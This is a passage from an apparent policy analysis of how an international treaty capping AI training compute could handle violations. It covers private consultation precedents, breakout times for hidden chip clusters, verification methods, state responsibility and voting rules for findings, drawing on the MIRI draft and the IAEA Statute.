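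### The Standing Consultative Commission and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States and the Soviet Union consulted privately about compliance through the Standing Consultative Commission. The ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against ballistic missiles, created the Commission, and the two governments also used it for the SALT agreements on offensive missiles. Each government appointed a commissioner, and the delegations met at least twice a year, usually in Geneva. They kept their proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed otherwise. The Commission could clear up misunderstandings, but it had no judge or majority vote, so it could not find either side in breach without that side's consent.

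The U.S.-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission dealt well with small problems. In 1976 the Soviet side acknowledged that it had fallen behind in dismantling old missile launchers, which it had to do as new submarines replaced them. It promised to finish by June and agreed not to start sea trials of any more of those submarines until it had. The American side also put opaque shelters over missile silos during construction work, despite a promise not to hide such things from satellites. The two governments settled that question with a clause in the second SALT treaty.

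The radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was a much harder case. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that neither could use them to guide a nationwide defence. The United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar by satellite in 1983. It stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia. American officials raised it in the Commission, where the Soviet side maintained that it was for tracking objects in space.

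The private talks did not settle the matter. President Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of a probable violation in January 1984, and his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, later complained that the Commission had become a means of covering up Soviet violations. The United States tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar. Construction stopped in 1987. In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and on 23 October its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

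Chayes and Chayes regard this as a case where patience worked. The ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout, and Washington never seriously tried to abandon it over the radar. But consultation was only part of the reason for the good outcome. In the six years between discovery and admission, a reforming government that wanted a new arms treaty came to power in the Soviet Union. Public pressure and the American conditions probably helped as well.

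Chayes and Chayes also mention the possibility that tolerating a doubtful case led to a clear violation. The Soviet Union had earlier built similar radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which arguably already broke the rule. The United States didn't react, and some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to build the next one still further inland.

The United States could wait six years because an unfinished radar was useless, and even a finished one would have needed a network of interceptor missiles around it. An unfinished training run may be just as useless, but it can be finished in a week.

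### An inspection that nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, members should first try, whenever possible, to resolve doubts between themselves. A state that receives a question must answer it within 10 days. The state asking can also send its question through the Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours and sets the same 10-day limit. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have experts examine the evidence or hold a special session of its own. If the doubt remains unresolved after 60 days, the state that raised it can request a special session of all the members.

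The Council must tell every member about any request it receives, so only a direct exchange between two states is private. A government that wants to avoid embarrassing another government therefore has a reason to approach that government directly before going to the Council.

A member can also skip these steps and demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it can't refuse the inspection. A few allies can't block an inspection either, because the Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.

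No member appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Inspectors must still stay prepared, and the director-general was reporting to the Council on their readiness as recently as July 2025 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). After the 2018 attack on Douma, in Syria, Greengarden described such a request as "uncharted territory" (*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2020). Governments have continued to use other methods since. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, and urged Sudan to complete its own national investigation, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference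 of the States Parties*.

Governments probably avoid demanding challenge inspections because the demand is a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious and may have revealed an intelligence source for no benefit. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. Supporters of consultation might instead say that quiet questions have made these inspections unnecessary, but that is hard to believe because Syria's government lied about its weapons for years. A compute treaty could make inspections less dramatic by having inspectors routinely visit undeclared sites, some chosen at random, so that a visit to Norland's warehouse would not by itself be an accusation.

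### Which compute violations suit consultation

Consultation works best when the state wants to comply and can undo the damage. The following cases start with the most suitable.

| Violation | Likely cause | Suitability for private consultation |
|---|---|---|
| A state declares a data centre two weeks late | Slow administration | Good, because inspectors can check the site and the state can fix its reporting |
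| A state miscounts the chips in a declared cluster | Clerical error or an unclear rule | Good, because a recount settles it |
| A company hides chips from its own government | Weak domestic control | Good if the government opens the site at once |
| A laboratory exceeds the training limit because it counts operations differently | Unclear rule | Partial, because talks can settle the rule but the model already exists |
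| A government runs a concealed training project | Deliberate choice | Poor, because the state gains from every day of talks |

A case under the ozone treaty closely resembles the miscounted cluster. Armenia asked to revise its 2020 to 2022 figures, which are used to calculate its limits on certain refrigerant gases. The committee found the evidence insufficient, and its draft decision invited Armenia to supply what was missing, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. Nobody had to accuse Armenia of cheating, but the committee didn't simply accept the new figures either. This matters because a state could use a series of convenient corrections to hide a real violation.

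When a company has hidden chips, the government may be the committee's best ally. Its police can immediately enter the building, seize records and arrest people, none of which an international inspector can do. A public declaration against the state could make its officials defensive just when the committee needs their help.

A company's secret cluster and a government's may look identical in a satellite picture, so the committee often won't know which it has found when it decides whether to consult. The government's reply can help it tell. A government that knew nothing about Norland's warehouse loses little by letting inspectors in the next morning, whereas one that built it has a great deal to hide. A prompt offer of access is therefore decent evidence of innocence, and a request for another month to investigate is a bad sign.

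### The problem of time

The main objection to private consultation is that it warns a violator and gives it time to act. Norland could finish its training run, copy the model or move the chips before anyone else knew of the problem. Norland's chips could reach twice the MIRI draft's training limit in the 10 days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer, and about thirteen times the limit in 60 days.

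Delay also weakens deterrence. In the repeated game used earlier, suspension began in the round after detection. Suppose instead that *m* rounds of consultation come first, and that the violator keeps cheating through all of them. It then collects the gain from cheating for longer and suffers the penalty later, so the condition for compliance becomes

*q*(*c − p*) × *r*ᵐ⁺¹/(1 − *r*) ≥ (*d − c*)(1 + *q*(*r* + *r*² + … + *r*ᵐ))

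A short phase of private consultation weakens deterrence only slightly, but an open-ended one can make the treaty fail. With the original values, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 0.11 without consultation to about 0.14 with one round, 0.24 with three, and 0.61 with five. With six rounds, even certain detection won't deter cheating.

Supporters of private consultation can accept this and set a fixed deadline, after which the case goes to the committee for a formal decision. The referral has to be automatic, because the accused state can always suggest one more meeting. Even the five days that the MIRI draft allows for an explanation would be long enough for Norland's chips to exceed the training limit.

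A deadline for private consultation could depend on the size of the cluster. Seventeen H100 chips, just above the MIRI draft's threshold for declaration, would need nearly four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a month of consultation would do no harm. Five hundred would need almost seven weeks. But the committee may not know how long a hidden cluster has been running, and a state could divide a large project among several small sites.

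A better safeguard is to make the state stop computing while it talks. The Soviet promise in 1976 to keep new submarines from sea trials worked in roughly this way, because the Soviet Union couldn't gain from being late. Norland's consultations might stay private for two weeks if it cut the power to the warehouse on the first day and let inspectors seal the machines. An innocent government would lose some computing time, but the treaty could compensate it. If Norland refused, the private phase would end immediately.

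The member that raises the question should also put it in writing and reserve its legal rights. Otherwise Norland might later argue, under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, that the member had known about the warehouse and accepted it.

Even these conditions don't suit a case in which members already have good evidence of a secret government project. A private letter would then mainly give the project's managers a chance to move the chips. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by making consultation the normal first step but never a precondition for an inspection. A compute treaty could do the same, letting members send inspectors before asking questions, provided that they were willing to request the inspection.

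## Whether unlicensed compute can be defined and proved in time

Releasing the other members from their obligations, suspending rights, using force and consulting in private are all hard to justify if nobody can say exactly what the violation was. Inspectors who opened Norland's warehouse could count its 5,000 chips in an afternoon. They would need much longer to learn how long the chips had been running, what they had trained and who in the government knew. The treaty's wording determines how much of this the committee has to establish, and a training run may finish before the committee does.

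### What the committee would have to prove

Undeclared chips are the easiest violation to prove because nobody has to show that the chips ever ran. The MIRI draft limits an undeclared cluster to the equivalent of sixteen H100s. The limit covers both memory (1,280 gigabytes in total) and computing capacity, which the draft rates at 989 trillion operations per second per chip. It applies to chips that share a site, are linked by a fast connection or work on the same job. Inspectors need a count of the chips, their specifications and a copy of the state's register.

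This violation is also easy to commit by accident. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit, so a university could violate the rule if two departments bought servers without telling each other. A firm storing enough broken chips could also violate it, because the draft counts a broken chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

The drafters' own timetable makes some innocent breaches almost certain. Article V gives each state 120 days to find and declare every covered cluster, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take about two years. A state that took those two years would be in breach from the fifth month. A real treaty would need a later deadline for small clusters, or a rule excusing states that are still searching.

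An unapproved training run takes more work to prove. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations is lawful if inspectors have approved it. The committee would have to show that somebody trained a model, that the run passed 10²² operations and that no approval exists. The approval is easy to check, but the rest requires logs, code or a witness. The draft's definition of a training run includes adapting a finished model and large searches for the best settings if they change the model's parameters. Someone might plan such a search to stay under 10²² operations and then let it run a few days too long. Sixteen H100s, which a laboratory may keep without declaring, pass that threshold in about 18 days at 40% of their rated speed.

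To show that a run exceeded the 10²⁴ cap, the committee also needs the total number of operations. If it has no reliable logs, it must estimate the total from the number of chips, their rated speed, the running time and the *utilisation*, which is the fraction of the rated speed that the chips reach. Suppose inspectors know that a thousand H100s ran for 29 days. The run would total about 7.4 × 10²³ operations at 30% utilisation, which is under the cap, and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ at 50%, which is over it.

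The MIRI draft also sets a lower cap, which bans more than 10²³ operations of further training on any model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them, so the drafters wanted to limit how much people could improve them. The committee therefore has to know which model, if any, a run started from, as well as how large the run was. A software firm that adapted a public model for hospitals might honestly believe the higher cap applied.

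Refusing an inspection is the quickest violation to establish, because 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for access, it is clear whether the state has let the inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that a treaty can define a refusal as a breach in itself or let the verifier presume that the state is hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Under either rule, the committee could act against Norland without knowing what its chips had computed.

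Some refusals would still be innocent. A private owner might demand a court order, or the two governments might disagree about who should be on the inspection team, because the inspected state has to approve its members. The MIRI draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state, so a government could lawfully refuse the twenty-first. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent most disagreements about the team. To deal with owners who demand a court order, a state would need a domestic law that lets officials open a building within the 24 hours.

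### Responsibility for provinces and companies

If a company hid the chips, the committee also has to decide whether the state broke the treaty. Under strict responsibility, the state is in breach as soon as a forbidden cluster exists on its territory, even if its officials didn't know about it. Under a duty of reasonable care, the state is in breach only if it did less than a competent government should have done to prevent or find the cluster.

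The MIRI draft uses both standards. It includes a near-guarantee that clusters are declared, but requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and accumulation of loose chips. If a trader in Norland built an undeclared cluster out of loose chips, Norland's government could have made every reasonable effort and still be in breach of the guarantee.

A reasonable-care standard is fairer to the state but takes longer to apply. The committee would have to look at Norland's laws, the number of its inspectors, the warnings they received and how they responded. Governments would dispute every point, and the committee might treat a state with a weak administration more leniently than one that had built a good inspectorate but missed a single site.

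In China, for example, the central government would sign the treaty, but provincial and city governments would do much of the daily enforcement, and they have their own reasons to protect local industry. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local authorities in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Enforcement improved after the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them. A province that had attracted a large data centre or a prestigious AI laboratory might be just as reluctant to let anyone shut it down. American states also compete for data centres, so the problem isn't confined to one-party systems.

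Under a duty of reasonable care, Beijing could argue that it had passed a strict national law and that a provincial official had ignored it. Strict responsibility would rule out that defense, but general international law largely does so already. The United Nations' articles on state responsibility treat the acts of a local authority as acts of the state, even when officials exceed their powers or disobey instructions. The choice between the two standards therefore matters mainly when a company acts without any official's help.

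In that case strict responsibility has a serious drawback. Although it gives a government a reason to search hard for hidden clusters, it also gives it a reason to keep quiet about any it finds, because reporting one proves the state's own breach. Baker and colleagues suggest assigning blame according to whether the government reported the violation. A host government can usually be expected to notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so a prompt report suggests that the company acted alone. Silence suggests that the government was involved, but it is weaker evidence than a report because the government may have missed the site.

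Drafters could combine the two standards. Norland would be strictly responsible for putting things right, so it would have to open, seal and declare the warehouse no matter who was to blame. It would lose rights or face sanctions only if its officials knew about the chips, should have known, or failed to act within a day or two of finding out. The committee could then secure the site before investigating the government.

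Some treaty proposals would rely on politically independent national regulators. That is unrealistic in China, where regulators answer to the Party and the government, but independence may not be essential. International inspectors already work in China's civil nuclear sector alongside national agencies that lack it. The inspectors need those agencies to be technically competent and to provide access to the site.

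### Assuming the worst about an unauthorised run

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could show that a half-finished training run would produce such an AI, and the people running it might not know either. Under Article II, the parties therefore assume that unauthorised development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the limits in Article IV.

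The assumption works well for a secret run above 10²⁴ operations, which hardly anyone would conduct by accident, but it is much too broad for smaller runs. A company that trains a weather model with 2 × 10²² operations and forgets to report it might come under the same assumption as a secret project fifty times larger. This depends on whether the "limits" in Article IV include the duty to report or only the outright bans, and the wording allows both readings. Article II has no provision for the state to rebut the assumption, even though the assumption can be one step towards justifying an attack.

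A better clause would make the assumption conclusive above the caps and rebuttable below them. The weather company could hand over its code, data and finished model for testing, and if the tests confirmed its account, the committee would treat the case as a reporting failure. Article XIII already lets the technical body test models from declared runs, so the body would need few new powers.

### How fast a run can finish

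The *breakout time* is the time a violator needs to obtain what the treaty forbids. For a training cap, it is the number of operations at the cap divided by the speed of the cluster. An H100 running at 40% of its 989 TFLOP/s performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so for *N* chips

time to the cap = 10²⁴ / (*N* × 3.96 × 10¹⁴) seconds

A thousand chips need about 29 days. By comparison, the MIRI draft's complaint procedure can take six days if the Executive Council decides at once (five for the state to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors). The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. A member with credible information can also ask for an inspection straight away under Article X, which leaves only the 24 hours for admitting inspectors.

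| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Share of the cap reached after 24 hours | Share of the cap reached after six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 293 days | 0.3% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 5.9 days | 17% | Over the cap |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 34% | Over the cap |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Over the cap | Over the cap |

If the complaint goes out on the day the run starts, the six-day procedure gets inspectors inside before the run passes the cap for any cluster smaller than about 4,900 H100s. Norland's 5,000 chips would pass the cap about three and a half hours before the inspectors arrived. At half their rated speed, the rate used for the earlier Norland figures, they would pass it more than a day sooner than that. An immediate inspection would catch Norland at 17% of the cap and would be in time for clusters of up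 to about 29,000 chips.

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter breakout times of two years with 16 chips, 11.7 days with 1,000 and 1.2 days with 10,000. They assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format, FP8, in which an H100 works twice as fast as in the 16-bit format used here. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic for the developer. If these assumptions hold, the six-day procedure is fast enough only for clusters below about 1,950 chips, and the immediate inspection only for those below about 11,700.

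All of these figures overstate the committee's chances of acting in time, because they assume a complaint on the first day of the run, which is unlikely. If the run goes unnoticed for three weeks, the six-day procedure will finish before the run passes the cap only if the cluster has fewer than about 1,100 chips at 40% utilisation. Clusters that small are hard to find, and the very large ones that are easy to find can pass the cap overnight.

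The lower cap on old models is even harder to enforce. Norland's chips could apply 10²³ operations to a downloaded model in about 14 hours, so an immediate inspection would still come too late.

Inspectors who detect a run after it passes the cap may still be in time to prevent a dangerous system. The drafters set the cap of 10²⁴ operations below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, so Norland wouldn't have a dangerous system just by passing it. Norland's 5,000 chips would need about 19 months for a run of 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors who missed the cap by a few weeks would still stop such a run near its beginning. A state with 100,000 hidden chips could finish the same run in about a month, which would leave inspectors much less time.

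Timing is another reason to make an undeclared cluster a serious violation in its own right. Before a cluster can run, somebody has to buy the chips, prepare a building and connect the power, which gives other members weeks or months to notice. The committee loses that time if it has to wait for evidence of training.

### Why a fixed number goes stale

Better algorithms shorten all of these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, and sixteen chips could train it in less than seven months instead of five years. In a little over four years it would take 10²², and a laboratory could train it without asking permission.

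Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, which Scher and colleagues count as roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size could make a threshold obsolete very quickly. Their draft therefore restricts research on training methods as well as training itself, and provides for testing models from the monitored band to see how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute.

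Al Ramiah and colleagues propose regularly convening an expert panel to revise the threshold. The panel would run a broad set of tests on new models and could lower the threshold when a new model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute. They recommend a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. They also want regulators to be able to act quickly, as under the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's compute thresholds without full approval from the Parliament.

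Fast revision makes it more likely that a limit will change during a run. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. The draft has no transition rule for runs already under way, so a treaty should add one. The rule might require developers to pause such a run and report it, and treat them as violators only if they continued the run.

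Lowering the chip threshold also has drawbacks. The drafters mention eight H100s as a possible future limit. Under that limit, two eight-chip servers in one room would be enough for a violation. Far more universities and small firms would have to register, and inspectors would have to look for clusters of the size they find hardest to locate.

### What inspectors can detect

An H100 draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can detect its substations, power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Norland's warehouse, at 3.5 megawatts, falls in the uncertain range.

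For smaller sites, investigators rely more on paperwork and people. They can compare each state's register with sales records from chipmakers and server companies, which go back several years. Very few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so new production is easier to follow than chips that have already changed hands several times.

Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in the records. Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, though they give no source for the estimate. That many chips would fill between 20 and 200 warehouses like Norland's. With that much uncertainty, an American government could doubt a Chinese register even if China had compiled it honestly, and Chinese officials would have suspicions about secret American facilities.

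Inspectors must find undeclared chips and check what the declared ones are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, each of which could in principle do both. Three use hardware: security features inside the AI chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power draw. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and ordinary site inspections as useful supplements that can't verify compliance on their own.

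The methods that depend on people were the closest to ready in July 2025, when the paper appeared. A large project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, without counting everyone who built or maintained the data centres. To make it safer for such people to come forward, the MIRI draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, offers them and their families asylum, and makes retaliation a treaty violation. But a small, loyal team might never produce a whistleblower, and Baker and colleagues warn that projects will need fewer people as AI automates more of the work.

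Chips that report on themselves would reveal the most, but their security was poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and checking that a chip runs approved software. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that developing mechanisms that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years.

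External devices avoid some of these problems because technicians can attach them to existing chips. An inspector could compare a cluster's measured power use with what its declared job should need, or rerun random parts of a declared training run on a trusted computer to see whether the results match. Both methods leave a margin of error, and a precise system might need a sensor for every chip, or millions in total. Baker and colleagues list several technical problems that researchers still had to solve before anyone could rely on these devices.

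Their analysis also concerns thousands of chips running for several months, whereas the MIRI draft requires a declaration for anything more than 16 H100s. They caution that small violations could fall within the margin of error. The case that verification would be reliable is therefore much stronger for a project like Norland's than for a cluster in a university basement, where a finding would probably depend on a sales record or information from an employee.

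None of this shows a committee how often inspectors would catch a cheat. Scher and colleagues rate each method as very useful or somewhat useful for each size of cluster, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence unclear. In the earlier deterrence calculations, the detection rate needed to deter cheating ranged from 0.11 to 0.94, depending on the temptation to cheat. These ratings can't show whether a treaty would reach the required rate.

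### How certain the committee must be

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 sites, 100 of which have violations, and their sensor flags 90% of the violating sites and 5% of the compliant ones. These rates are invented for illustration. The sensor flags 90 violating sites and 495 compliant ones, so a flagged site has only about a 15% chance of having a violation.

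A second, independent method with the same error rates flags 81 of those guilty sites and about 25 of the innocent ones. The chance that a site flagged by both is guilty rises to about 77%, and a third independent flag raises it to about 98%. This is the main advantage of several kinds of evidence. But two intelligence reports that come from the same informant count as one, and a power reading adds nothing to a satellite image if both only show that a factory uses a lot of electricity.

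A single flag should therefore be enough to send inspectors but not to suspend anyone's rights. The MIRI draft partly follows this approach. It requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection but sets no standard of proof for a finding under Article XI, where the Council "determines" that a violation occurred. Investigators of the sarin attacks in Syria used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian forces were responsible. A compute treaty could adopt that standard for mild, reversible measures and require something closer to certainty for permanent ones.

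Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence with increasingly burdensome steps: requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause of the suspected cluster, and partial penalties. For a fast cluster, the pause would have to come near the beginning, because the run could finish during the investigation.

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, the owner of chips in a declared facility must switch them off if the technical body can't get enough assurance that they are staying within the rules. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off. Nobody has to prove a violation first, so honest operators could lose the use of their chips only because the monitoring equipment wasn't good enough.

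A treaty could extend the rule to suspected sites, so that the power cut suggested earlier for private consultations would also apply as soon as the Council called for an inspection. If Norland kept its machines running, inspectors outside the fence might be able to show that they were on from the building's heat or electricity supply, well before anyone knew what the chips had been computing.

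## Who makes the finding and who must be told

A heat reading taken outside the fence may show that Norland's machines are running, but it has no legal effect until someone with authority acts on it. The treaty must specify who decides whether Norland has broken the rules and who must then be told. Drafters can let each state decide for itself, require consensus in a committee, let a large majority decide without the accused state, or make a finding follow automatically from a recorded fact.

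### Four ways to reach a finding

A decision rule can fail by letting someone block a true finding or force a false one. The table is for a committee of fifteen members, including the accused state.

| Decision rule | Who can block a true finding | Who can force a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Each state judges for itself | Nobody | Any state, though the finding binds only that state |
| Consensus | Any member, including the accused | Nobody, unless all fifteen agree |
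| Two-thirds majority without the accused | Five of the other fourteen | Ten of the other fourteen |
| Automatic finding on a technical trigger | Anyone who can keep inspectors or sensors from recording the fact | Anyone who can falsify the record (a faulty sensor can do it too) |

States in two-party treaties often judge each other's compliance for themselves. Scher and colleagues note that the INF and START treaties left implementation and verification to each side. Moscow couldn't block Washington's judgment of its conduct, but it didn't have to accept it. Under the same rule in a treaty with a hundred members, each member could reach a different conclusion about Norland, and a government that wanted to escape the cap would need only its own finding that Norland had violated the treaty.

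The voting rule affects how often the committee errs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of the fourteen other members, judging independently, recognises a real violation 80% of the time and wrongly sees one in an innocent state 10% of the time. If all fourteen must agree, the committee will miss about 96% of real violations. If ten votes are enough, it will miss about 13% and will almost never find an innocent state in violation. If each state judges for itself, there is a 77% chance that at least one will accuse an innocent state.

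Governments don't vote independently, though. If five of the fourteen depend on Norland for trade or arms, they can block a finding against it however good the evidence is. Under a simple majority Norland would need seven such allies, but eight hostile states could then declare it non-compliant when it had complied.

How a committee counts abstentions can matter as much as the size of the majority. Under the Statute of the IAEA, its 35-member Board of Governors decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting. *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations* (Murphy, 2025) reports that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The September 2026 resolution to report Iran to the Security Council got 23 votes in favour. Each resolution won more than 85% of the votes cast for or against, but both would have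 failed under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, or 24 votes.

The IAEA also has an automatic rule, under which a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions, unless the General Conference accepts that it couldn't pay. One Board member missed the September 2026 vote because it was in arrears, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. Suspending a member for persistently violating its agreements, however, requires a recommendation from the Board and the support of two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference.

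An automatic rule works for unpaid bills because the amount is easy to check. An undeclared cluster or a refused visit is nearly as clear, so a treaty could treat either as a finding of non-compliance as soon as inspectors recorded it. No ally could then protect Norland from the finding, but the inspectors would gain much more power, and so would anyone able to mislead them. The rule is much less suitable for estimates, such as whether a training run passed the cap, which may depend on an assumed utilisation rate. A vote that excludes the accused state seems a better way to settle those cases.

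### A council of two

The MIRI draft describes its Executive Council as emulating the nuclear Board of Governors, but the voting is very different. Under Article III, all "proactive" decisions require consensus between the Council's first two members, the United States and China. The draft doesn't define "proactive". The word may cover only new policies, because the article says that without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted", and a finding about past conduct isn't obviously a change. But Article III gives no other voting rule for findings, and with two members even a majority vote would require both. Either government could therefore almost certainly block a finding against itself.

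A single Council member could also stop the case much earlier, because Article X requires consensus for a challenge inspection. The deadline for opening a site starts only when the Council calls for an inspection. If the United States suspected a site in China, China could vote against the inspection and would never have to refuse it. The United States could do the same for a site at home. Each could also protect its allies, so Norland would need only one ally on the Council.

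Leaving out the accused state's vote works in a committee of fifteen but not in a committee of two, because the remaining member would be both accuser and sole judge. Neither government is likely to sign a treaty that gives its main rival that power.

Training permits also need both governments' agreement, so either government's inspectors can refuse one. The draft therefore makes it hard to get permission to train, but it also makes it hard to establish that one of the two governments trained without permission.

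Verification would continue after a veto. Under Article X, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and the technical body must give both of them everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. If China vetoed a finding, American analysts could still compare its declarations and monitoring data with their own intelligence. The American government could then publish its conclusion, restrict trade or, if it had credible evidence, take Protective Actions under Article XII. In effect, the treaty would let each of its two strongest members judge the other's compliance for itself, with better evidence than it would have without a treaty.

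The other members would be in a weaker position. The draft doesn't entitle them to the same data, and they might hear the two governments draw opposite conclusions from it. The Council can invite selected parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, but those parties have no vote.

A compromise might separate the factual finding from its consequences. The director-general, whom both governments appoint, could record that inspectors had found an undeclared cluster, and the record would stand unless both governments objected. Sanctions would still need both governments' votes. Each government would have to give up part of its veto over the technical body, which is a smaller concession than accepting its rival's verdict.

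The fifteen-member council in the related text from If Anyone Builds It avoids the problem because it decides by majority, even on inspections. If all fifteen voted, an accused member would need seven others to vote with it to defeat a finding. But the text doesn't bar the accused member from voting.

Even a finding approved by vote has limited effects. Article XI, paragraph 3 of the MIRI draft lists four measures. The Council can itself order two of them, extra monitoring or restrictions and the surrender of hardware, but sanctions and Protective Actions depend on other governments' decisions. The list does not include suspension of obligations.

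Article XI doesn't require anyone to tell the other members about a finding. A complaint goes to the accused state, the director-general and the Council. Under the drafters' commentary, sending the Council's recommendations on to the UN is optional. A small member could therefore keep selling chips to Norland without knowing that the Council had found it in violation.

### Reporting without a finding

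Miotti's draft has nearly the opposite gap. Under Article II, a state must report dangerous AI development to the UN Security Council on suspicion alone, before anyone has established a violation. Article VIII adds a duty to report suspected non-compliance with the treaty but doesn't name a recipient. No agency exists yet to make a finding, so Article XII leaves two states that disagree about a breach to negotiate or choose another peaceful method.

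This arrangement is fast because no committee has to agree before the report goes out. But the Security Council would then have to decide what the report meant. The United States and China could each use their vetoes there to protect themselves as easily as on the MIRI council. Russia, Britain and France could also protect themselves with their Security Council vetoes.

### The duty to notify under the IAEA Statute

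Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1956 Statute covers both the finding of non-compliance and the duty to report it. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director-general, who sends the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy the problem and reports the non-compliance to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Statute uses "shall" for each of these steps, but penalties are optional. If the state doesn't fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board "may" cut off assistance or ask for the return of materials and equipment.

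A paper from a research centre in Vienna, VCDNP (2022), interprets the Statute as requiring the Board to report non-compliance. The Board's delay in reporting has ranged from none to more than a year. It reported North Korea to the Security Council on the day of its finding in April 1993. It reported Iran 133 days after its finding of September 2005, and again in September 2026, 454 days after its finding of June 2025. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the latest finding to June 2026, but the Board's resolutions date it to June 2025.

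The 454 days are hard to reconcile with the wording of the Statute. In a June 2026 resolution, the IAEA (2026) recalled that it had made the finding "in the context of Article XII.C", the paragraph that contains the duty to report. According to an AFP report carried by Space War, the Board also said in the 2025 resolution that the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence. Under Article III of the Statute, the agency "shall notify" the Council of such questions. The Board still treated the report as a separate decision, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains.

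The Statute sets no deadline, which gives the Board flexibility. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides the process into steps and notes that the Board can take the later ones in sequence or simultaneously. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, points out that the agreements states sign with the IAEA add more flexibility by letting the Board decide what counts as non-compliance and whether to report it. The agreements also oblige the Board to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance. IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance.

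The director-general can exercise discretion even before the Board meets. In 2003 the Bush administration wanted Mohamed ElBaradei, then director-general, to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran because it expected the word to trigger a report to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and preferred to wait. ElBaradei's lawyers advised him that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and what to call it, and that "non-compliance" and "breach" meant the same thing. He wrote "breaches", and the Board used the same language in its resolution. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) similarly says the Board's rules of procedure leave reporting largely to the director-general's discretion.

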